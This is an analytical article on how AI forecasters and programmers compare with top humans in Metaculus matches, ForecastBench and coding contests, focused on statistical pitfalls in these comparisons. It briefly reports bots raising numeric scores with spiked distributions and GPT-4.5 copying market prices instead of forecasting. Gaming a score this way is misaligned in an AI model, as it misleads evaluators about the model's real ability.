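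A simple in-house bot's results are also weak evidence of how well the best AI forecasters perform. Metaculus's bot came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Cup, while Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems, came third.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

The FutureEval matches compare teams and have a much stronger pool of human forecasters. To calculate a team's forecast, Metaculus takes the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and averages their probability distributions on numeric questions.

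Metaculus picks its bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer. In spring 2026, it set aside the 100 questions it was also giving to the Pros, ranked the 173 bots by their total scores on the rest, and made the top ten the team. Metaculus describes this as a qualification tournament, comparable to the earlier results that earned the Pros their places. It has used this method since early 2025, and the two matches before that used a more complicated one.

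If Metaculus had instead picked the ten bots that scored highest on the shared questions, it would have selected bots for luck and then counted that luck as skill, as with the 27 private versions of Meta's models on Chatbot Arena. In the spring results, the top ten depended on which questions were counted. When only the shared questions were counted, Panshul42 and hypotrochoid-bot replaced pgodzinai and CumulativeBot, which were in the top ten over the whole tournament.

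The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each of the six matches. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each score into the probability that the bots would have put on the correct answer, on average, where the Pros put 60% on it.

| Match | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
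| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 | 59.8% |

For spring 2026, Metaculus published a one-sided p-value of 0.247, equivalent to about 0.49 in a two-sided test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and p-value, which imply the approximate interval in the last row.

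The Pros clearly won three of the first four matches, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus suggests the Pros may have been improving too, since they had time to practice as a team and access to better AI tools. The Pros it asked said that learning to work together had helped more than the tools. Even so, the human comparison group could use AI, and the results might have been different against unaided Pros.

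The bots made their large gain, almost 19 points, between the April–June 2025 match and spring 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, so luck is a poor explanation. An easier mix of questions also explains little of the gain. Bots had done worst on multiple-choice questions, which made up 17 of the 93 questions in the 2025 match but only 9 of 99 in spring. If the 2025 match had used the spring mix, and the bots had scored the same on each type of question, their average would have been about −18.7 instead of −20.0. The further gain of one point between spring and summer is well within chance (p = 0.784).

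### What a statistical tie leaves open

Metaculus published its spring analysis in September 2026 under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Both parts of that title are slightly stronger than the data support. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, distinguishing a gap of 1.25 points from zero would take about 800 questions, eight times as many as the match had. The summer interval is also consistent with a real difference in either direction. If the Pros gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, the ends of that interval would correspond to bots giving it about 56% or about 64%.

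In the spring match, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions. Two teams with an equal chance of winning each question would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero. A team can win most questions narrowly by being slightly too confident and then lose heavily on the rest. The number of wins therefore doesn't prove that the Pros were more accurate, though someone could have used it to report a clear human victory.

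In spring, the Pros also had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Bots had the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. The shorter window matters less for software than it would for people, but the bots did not benefit from discussion.

Some of the rules helped the bots on numeric questions. Metaculus rejects forecasts, from bots or people, that put almost no probability inside the range a question allows, which spares bots the penalty for their worst errors. Bots can also upload distributions with a spike at every whole number, which raises their score on questions about counts without any better judgment, while people have to shape a curve by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus finds this happening, it converts the questions to a different format. In spring, the bot team outscored the Pros only on numeric questions,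 by 3.47 points, though there were only 27 such questions.

### Individuals, top teams and the whole field

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions, and these rankings suggest a different history.

| Comparison | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's score against the Pro team | −20.03 | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Pros who finished above every bot | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
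| Pros in the top ten places | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Between 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team closed nearly the whole gap, but the individual ranking barely changed. By summer, the team score had hardly moved, while the number of Pros ranked above every bot had fallen from nine to four. Someone who followed only the team scores would therefore date the breakthrough to spring, a season earlier than someone who followed only the individual rankings.

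The number of Pros who finish above every bot is easily changed because it depends only on where the best bot places, and that depends on whether Metaculus ranks by total or average points. In spring, Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th on total points. Its average of 23.16 points was higher than those of six of the ten Pros, so only four would have finished above it in a ranking by average. Its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35, so this doesn't show that it was better than those six Pros, but the count of nine in ten Pros above every bot is partly due to the questions it missed.

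The individual ranking also doesn't measure how well a Pro would forecast alone. Each Pro could see nine colleagues' forecasts before the question closed, while each bot worked without seeing the others' forecasts. A Pro's individual score therefore includes some of the benefit of being in a team.

Combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. In spring, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points individually and the ten highest-scoring bots on the same questions averaged 17.3, but the gap of about five points shrank to 1.25 when the two groups were scored as teams. The best bot from the qualifying questions scored −4.51 when Metaculus matched it alone against the Pro team, whereas teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or slightly better. This may be because the Pros had already had a chance to correct one another's mistakes, which probably left fewer for the median to remove.

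In July 2024, Metaculus asked its users whether the winning bot in any of its quarterly tournaments would beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025. They gave this a 19% chance, and it did not happen. The question compared one bot with the combined judgment of ten people, which is a harder test for AI than comparing two teams or ranking individuals.

Adding more bots to the team eventually lowers its score. Wilson reports that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top bots had done in 2024. The field includes many bots that nobody would choose for their accuracy. In spring, Metaculus itself ran more than sixty bots to compare language models, including older ones. Eleven of these bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for news. Such near-copies tend to share their mistakes, so combining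 them helps little.

Quoting −12.08 as the result for "AI" against professionals would be misleading, because it compares all 274 bots with ten people who had excellent records. The fair human equivalent of all the bots would be everyone who signed up for an open tournament. The figure is useful to someone who picks a forecasting bot without checking its record, because a typical bot still scored well below the Pros in summer 2026.

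### How AI could win the Cup and only tie with the Pros

The news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had finished first and second in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Earlier in the season, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

The Cup and the match with the Pros measured different things. An AI developer wins the Cup if one entry finishes first, no matter how the other AI entries do. The bots win the match if their combined forecast is better, on average, than that of ten selected people.

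When several AI systems are about as good as the best human entrants, an AI will often win. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted. Suppose that these five bots and five people were the only real contenders, and that all ten were equally good. The chance that a bot would come first is one half, and the chance that bots would take both of the top two places is

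5/10 × 4/9 = 22%

The AI systems could therefore have taken the top two places without being better than the leading humans. The result is much stronger evidence that several AI systems belong among the leaders, because the great majority of Cup entrants never get near the top ten.

A Cup also has few questions, which makes it hard to separate entrants of similar skill. In the spring match, the best Pro's average score had a margin of error of about 6.4 points over 99 questions. With 50 questions of the same kind, it would be about 9 points, more than the difference between the best and worst of the ten Pros. The Cup's top ranks change a good deal from season to season. Astral Codex Ten found that only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through summer, and that Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

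The human pools probably differed too. Anyone can enter the Cup, but Pros don't have to. Metaculus doesn't name the Pros in its match results, so readers can't tell how many of them also played in the Cup. In the summer match, Pros took the top four individual places, ahead of all 274 bots, in the same season that an AI won the Cup. Both results rank individuals, so teams can't explain the difference. It could come from luck, stronger human opponents in the match, or the Pros' access to one another's forecasts.

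De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote before the Cup ended that such tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Alexander (2026) was less cautious in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, citing the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. The Cup and two matches against Pros all point to a very small gap between the best AI systems and the best people, which is good support for "equal". The evidence for "beat" is weaker because it comes from a single Cup, and the Pro team was still a fraction of a point ahead in the summer match.

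Another AI victory would be more informative than the first, especially if the same systems finished near the top again. The Fall 2026 Cup opened on August 28 and runs until January 1, 2027, so it has no final ranking yet (Metaculus, 2026).

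## ForecastBench and its superforecaster scores from 2024

Metaculus recruits people for every match, so its human results are always current. Other researchers save money by using a frozen baseline, meaning human results collected once and reused to judge later AI systems. The main example in forecasting is ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024. AI systems answer a new set of its questions every two weeks. Superforecasters are people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The institute has published their results from only one round, in July 2024. Two years later, it reported that AI had probably reached parity with them.

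### Who forecast in 2024

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 200 yes-or-no questions to two groups of people in *ForecastBench*. Some of the questions were "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Software generates these from regularly updated records. The rest were "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

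| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Source | Prolific and Facebook advertisements | Record in earlier tournaments |
| Assigned questions per person | 20 | 20 |
| Time | One hour | Nine days |
| Discussion | No | From about halfway |
| Average forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |

Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. The "superforecaster score" therefore belongs to a small crowd, not to a typical superforecaster.

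### The Brier score, with one calculation

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In March 2026 the institute began publishing a percentage instead, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

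Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A Brier score of 0.09 converts to an index of 70%, which does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and answering 50% to every question scores 50%.

ForecastBench averages the Brier scores on dataset and market questions separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. These were the results on the 200 questions in the first paper:

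| | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude scored about the same as the public overall but worse than the public on market questions, even though its prompt included the market price. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that the human forecasters also saw the price. When a market question was still open, the researchers scored forecasts against the latest market price, which favored forecasters who agreed with the market.

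At this stage the baseline was still concurrent. It became a frozen one as newer systems arrived.

### How difficulty adjustment links different questions

A 2026 system can't be tested fairly on the 2024 questions, because it may have learned some outcomes in training or find them online. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI that scored 0.108, against a superforecaster median of 0.111, on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. The reviewers did not accept this as proof that the AI was equal to superforecasters and recommended testing in live tournaments.

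ForecastBench therefore compares scores on different questions, and it has to allow for some questions being easier than others. In October 2025 the institute began subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − question's difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price is 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.16 for the price and 0.09 for the forecaster, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07, better than the market. Now suppose the price on an easier question is 95%, the forecast is 90%, and the event happens. The forecaster's ordinary score is an excellent 0.01, but the adjusted score is +0.0075, slightly worse than the market.

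Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that separates each forecaster's skill from each question's difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older AI by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a newer AI beats the same older one by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The method would rate the newer AI and the superforecasters as equal, even though they never answered the same question.

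This works only if the older AI is as good a forecaster in 2026 as it was in 2024. If its knowledge is out of date, it will do worse on recent questions, and beating it will look more impressive than it is. According to Dominus, the institute drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. That reduces the problem, but comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires a longer chain of models, and each link adds some error.

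The institute tested the adjustment with simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Adjusting for question difficulty is better than ignoring it, but it does not replace asking people and AI the same questions.

### From a clear human lead to "likely parity"

The table shows the published comparisons on one scale. The first two rows are Brier scores converted to the index, and the last row uses leaderboard figures reported in Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

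| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 69.0% | 65.1% | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | 71.5% | 68.2% | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6% | 67.9% | 2.7 |
| Autumn 2026 | 68.9% | 68.8% | 0.1 |

From October 2025 onward, the AI column hardly changes, while the superforecasters' published scores worsen even though they made no new forecasts in that time. Before publishing, the institute adds the average difficulty of its question pool back to every adjusted score so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores. When the pool gets harder, everyone's published score worsens.

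Dominus traced this effect on market questions. The superforecasters' index there fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The best AI's index rose only from 75.8% to 76.6% in the same period, but with the change in the pool removed, its adjusted score improved from about +0.002 to −0.022. That gain of 0.024 is larger than the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters in April, so the published index did not show most of the AI's real improvement.

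The public's rank can also mislead. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the median public forecast had fallen from 2nd to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. The public had started almost level with the best AI, so AI systems needed only a small improvement to pass it. The public's rank then depended on how many AI systems had entered, which makes it a poor measure of how far ahead they were. Harford gives the public 62.8% and ordinary language models "over 61", probably meaning models that are not shown market prices.

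Bastani and colleagues also extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity with superforecasters for November 2026. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the date to March 2027 using Brier scores, or May 2027 using the index. These two dates differ only because a straight line was drawn on a different scale. AI progressed faster than all of these central estimates, but within their stated ranges.

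### Why "indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal"

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested the assumption that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

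As with the near tie between Pros and bots, these figures do not rule out a real difference. A p-value of 0.16 typically means that the superforecasters led by about one standard error. A lead of that size is as consistent with a true lead twice as large as it is with no true lead. The gap for Cassi was much smaller, at roughly a quarter of a standard error.

To show equality, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. This takes a lot of data, whereas a small study can easily find "no significant difference" because its margin of error is wide. The July announcement includes no test for equality.

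It also reported that an AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. By August, Cassi led them on these questions by 0.0047 on the adjusted score. Given the margins of error Dominus calculated for the two scores, the true difference could be anywhere from a superforecaster lead of about 0.020 to a Cassi lead of about 0.029. The range is wide partly because only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. Those 57 questions count for half of their overall score.

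The institute called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". Other descriptions have been less careful. Harford explains the problem of different questions clearly but attributes the 68.9% to "the typical superforecaster", when it is the score of a crowd's median forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, says ForecastBench "directly compares" AI with human baselines. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, advertises that its agent is in the 90th percentile and ahead of the median superforecaster. That percentile is presumably among ForecastBench's entries, nearly all of which are AI systems.

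### Good Judgment's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It would lose business if clients believed AI forecasts were just as good, but readers can check most of its arguments against the benchmark's published design.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that the institute compared steadily improving AI with a two-year-old snapshot of people. The institute had already acknowledged this problem, writing that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". The age of the human scores doesn't show which side the error favors, because superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI, but the chain of difficulty estimates could be wrong in either direction. Wilson reported a near tie in Metaculus's concurrent match in summer 2026,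 which makes it less likely that ForecastBench is badly wrong about the best systems.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and did little updating. That is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them read one another's forecasts and discuss the questions for about half of the nine days. They did have less support than a team working for Good Judgment's clients. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, says that even a basic order involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. On ForecastBench, neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems can revise their forecasts after the deadline. The rule is even-handed, but the superforecasters' score probably understates what a full superforecasting team can do.

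The choice of questions probably favors AI. Half the score comes from dataset questions, which reward looking up records and calculating how often something has happened before. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on these questions, which is why it considered Cassi's lead on market questions significant. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It adds that developers now know the question types and data sources in advance, whereas the people tested in 2024 did not.

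Early leads on dataset questions have also proved unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. By mid-April, more questions had resolved and three of the models had dropped below the superforecasters. Good Judgment called the lead noise, which was reasonable at the time, but 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard by July.

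Critics also point out that AI gets many chances. ForecastBench's leaderboard had 273 entries in August 2026, and the best of a large field is usually lucky as well as good, as with Meta's 27 private models on Chatbot Arena. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a system, which removes some short-term luck but not the advantage of having many entries. Cassi was also in fourth place in the Metaculus Cup on August 20, according to de Neufville, which is better evidence that its ForecastBench result wasn't a fluke.

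The comparison favors the humans in at least one way. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results noted that the institute had compared single AI models with the median of a crowd. A fairer test would compare one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of people. The objection applies less to Cassi, which already combines several models.

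### Copying the market price

On the main leaderboard, AI systems are allowed to see the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Prices are usually accurate, so a system can score well by repeating them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring AI in October 2025, had almost exactly repeated the prices it saw. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

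The institute runs its own models with and without the market price. Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5% on market questions without the price and 68.1% with it. The first score is barely better than always answering 50%, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%. In August the superforecasters were about 4.7 points above that level and Cassi about 5.7. Since both had access to the price, only those points measure what they added to it.

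Dominus then compared the market with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Randomly resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times gave the margin of error around its adjusted score. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The data and code are public, and the superforecasters' published index follows from the formula that Dominus gives. But the method has three weaknesses, which matter most for the top entries.

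- Dominus writes that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were handed. The test in fact used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). A simpler count on the leaderboard shows the effect of this choice. There, 88% of entries did no better than the newer price and 75% did no better than the one in their prompts. The institute defends using the newer price because systems with search tools can look it up.
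- The correction is so strict that a single good forecaster would almost certainly fail it. To count as better than the market on its own, the best of 527 entries would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. With a margin of error like Cassi's, that would mean eliminating about 43% of the market's entire error. "None demonstrably beat the price" is therefore compatible with several entries beating it by a useful amount.
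- Without the correction, Cassi has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters 0.017. Dominus considers these figures fair because other people had already singled out both. That is true of the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference from the start. The institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the same leaderboard, so its p-value still includes the luck of the best of many.

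The analysis is good evidence that most AI entries add no information beyond the market price. It does not settle whether the best entries do, and the evidence that the superforecasters did is slightly clearer.

Good Judgment cites two other comparisons with markets, both small. The Financial Times tested an AI on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, of which there had been fewer than 15, and found that it did as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the AI relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which included no AI, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The Alaska race was still undecided, but the superforecasters led under either outcome. About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa,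 where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

### What forecasters expected, and the round still to come

In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts on AI and related fields, and 2033 among the public. "Likely parity" in July 2026 came well before all three dates, but parity falls short of beating the baseline, and in the autumn figures the best AI was still a tenth of a point behind.

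Respondents disagreed about what passing would mean. Many thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data but poor at geopolitical ones, where evidence is thin and context matters more. Others said the frozen baseline, the data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts would let AI pass without being the better forecaster. One pointed out that some system would eventually beat the baseline by chance. Another superforecaster expected the final improvement to be extremely hard, because it requires knowing when not to be confident. Good Judgment selected these individual comments, but the general doubts also appear in the institute's summary.

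The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions about quantities. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander cited the July announcement as the evidence on ForecastBench. The institute appears not to have published results from the new round by early December.

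If people and AI systems answer the same questions, the new round will replace two years of extrapolation with a direct comparison. Superforecasters now have much better AI tools than in 2024, so unless the institute restricts the use of these tools, the new baseline may measure people working with AI. Good Judgment expects the round only to "reset the clock", and unless the institute repeats it regularly, the new scores will become a fixed baseline, as the 2024 scores did.

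## Rankings in programming contests

In programming contests, people and AI systems can attempt the same new problems on the same day, so the comparison does not rely on old human scores. Contestants write programs to solve the problems, and a server runs each program on hidden tests. An AI that enters live cannot have seen the answers in training. The rules are public, grading needs no human judgment, and the other entrants are trying to win. These are good reasons to compare AI with contest entrants, but an AI's rank still depends on which contest it entered.

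### Who enters each contest

Most claims about AI and programming contests involve one of four pools.

| Contest | Who enters | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Anyone who registers on the website | Individuals, in regular online contests |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School students, up to four from each country | Individuals, six problems over two five-hour days |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals | University teams that did well in earlier rounds | Teams of three sharing one computer for five hours |
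| AtCoder World Tour Finals | About a dozen of the world's best contestants | Individuals, in an algorithm and a heuristic division |

Contestants at the IOI and ICPC have already been selected. Countries choose their olympiad students in national contests, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70,000 students enter the regional ICPC rounds each year. Codeforces does not select its users this way, and its size depends on who counts as a user. Zheng and colleagues put its active community at around 170,000 people, while the researchers behind AlphaCode, an early AI programmer, gave a figure of more than 500,000.

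Medals also mean different things in different contests. The ICPC gives gold to four teams, while the IOI gives it to about the top twelfth of contestants. Zhong's *IOI 2026* reports that 375 students took part in 2026, so 31 would receive gold.

OpenAI's o1-ioi results show how much two of these pools differ. The system reached the 98th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests, but the 49th when OpenAI entered it in the 2024 olympiad, where it scored 213 points out of 600. The problems and scoring were also different, but much of the drop should be expected when the comparison group changes from users of a public website to students their countries picked.

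### AlphaCode's two rankings

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, was the first AI system to compete at roughly the level of human contestants. It generated up to a million programs for a problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted up to ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports its results on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021. On average, 54.3% of the participants in those contests did better than AlphaCode, but its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months.

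Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often. Suppose 1,000 people have been active in the past six months, and 280 of them are better than AlphaCode. If all 280 enter every contest and each of the other 720 enters one in three, a typical contest has 280 people above AlphaCode and 240 below it. About 54% of participants would finish ahead of it, almost exactly the published figure. The contest ranking gives frequent contestants more weight because it counts people each time they compete, rather than once as the ranking by rating does.

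AlphaCode's rank depended more on assumptions about its speed than on the limit of ten submissions. Codeforces gives fewer points for slower solutions, and AlphaCode's speed depended on how many processors DeepMind gave it. If it had submitted its solutions instantly, 48.4% of participants would have beaten it, compared with 77.2% if it had used all the available time. Removing the submission limit improved its average rank from 54.3% to 48.8%, though it then needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

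### How OpenAI estimated o3's rating

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a Codeforces rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile. The rating came from simulated contests, not from an account that played live. OpenAI estimated it in four steps:

1. It took 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all held after o3's training data ended.
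2. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed every test.
3. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. This replaced o3's real speed with a human one.
4. OpenAI worked out where o3's total would have placed it in each contest, then found the rating that made those places most likely, given the ratings of the human entrants.

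The paper's results show that o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems. Picking ten of its 1,162 programs for each problem at random would have solved about 62, so the scoring function added about 11. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, yet o3's second submission was one of them. The rating therefore applies to a system that writes over a thousand programs per problem and chooses well among them.

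Some of the simulation's rules helped o3 and others held it back. Human entrants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest, whereas o3 could keep submitting until a program passed the full set. OpenAI considers this a small advantage, because the two sets of tests usually agree in top-division contests. OpenAI also left out one contest because it was inconvenient to grade an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the grader. Zheng and colleagues later found that OpenAI's models did badly on such problems. But OpenAI calculated that o3 would have earned a higher rating with its real speed on a large computer cluster than it did with the borrowed human times.

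OpenAI concluded that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants. The best contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with about 72% for o3.

The same rating can correspond to different percentiles. OpenAI's paper puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues put 804 at about the 29th. For ratings around 2100, the two papers give the 96th and 98.5th percentiles, respectively. OpenAI describes its pool as active participants, and Zheng and colleagues describe theirs as all human contestants, which probably explains much of the difference.

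### The 2025 olympiad, ICPC and AtCoder finals

In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in student contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 students at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The system, an ensemble of general-purpose models, competed in an online track under the same limits as the students, five hours and 50 submissions per problem. *LiveOIBench*, which compared 34 models with contestants at recent informatics olympiads, found a lower level of performance, with the best model, GPT-5, beating most contestants but not the top medalists.

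At the ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that the system's first submission was correct for 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. The eight wrong submissions add 160 minutes of penalty time, but this did not affect its rank because the ICPC ranks teams first by problems solved. The system had the same five hours and problem sheet as the students, and an official ICPC judge graded its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems and would have placed second among the university teams. Neither system was an official entrant, though VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show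 enterprise AI* says that ICPC rules and supervision applied to both.

The heuristic division of the AtCoder finals sets an optimization problem with no known perfect answer, and contestants try to get the best score they can. OpenAI's entry came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked for OpenAI. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the entry ran unaided for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists. OpenAI sponsored the event. Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025), but points on an optimization problem have no fixed relation to skill.

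OpenAI's entry beat 11 of the 12 human finalists, or 92%. This is not a weaker result than its 98th percentile finish at the olympiad, because these opponents had qualified as some of the best in the world.

In these reports, "the same conditions" covers problems, time and submissions, but not hardware. Each ICPC team shared one computer, while OpenAI could run several models at once. OpenAI did not name its AtCoder model, so it is hard to estimate how much computing power the model needed to finish second.

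### How the number of attempts changes an olympiad score

A contest's submission limit is a poor measure of how much work an AI does before each submission. The table shows three systems that passed the IOI's gold-medal threshold only when they had more attempts.

| System | Problems | Score with fewer submissions | Score with more submissions | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 213 (50 per problem) | 362 (10,000 per problem) | about 360 |
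| Nvidia's Nano-CC | IOI 2025 | 291 (one) | 468 (50 per problem) | 438 |
| Nvidia's Ultra-CC | IOI 2025 | 304 (one) | 502 (50 per problem) | 438 |

Human contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. A test with one attempt therefore understates what an AI could score under the contest rules, and 10,000 submissions would break those rules. The 50 programs submitted for o1-ioi were selected from thousands of candidates. A random selection of 50 would have scored 156 points instead of 213.

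A newer model can also look weak if its test is restrictive enough. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each of several olympiad problems, with its reasoning effort set to medium. It scored below the average contestant on all but one. By November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores on *IOI* (2026), an olympiad benchmark maintained by the testing company Vals AI. The two results suggest that how well AI appears to perform at the olympiad can vary widely with the model and the test, although a benchmark score is not a place in a live contest.

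### First place in 2026

OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder finals. The organizers of the two-day heuristic contest chose a problem meant to favor people. Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The contest accepted no submissions overnight, but an AI can keep working while people sleep.

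In the algorithm division, where each problem has an exact solution, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* show that the runner-up solved A, B and either D or E. No human solved C or E, so the third problem was D, which had held up the AI for about three hours. The AI scored nearly twice as many points because it also solved C and E, which were worth 4,000 points together.

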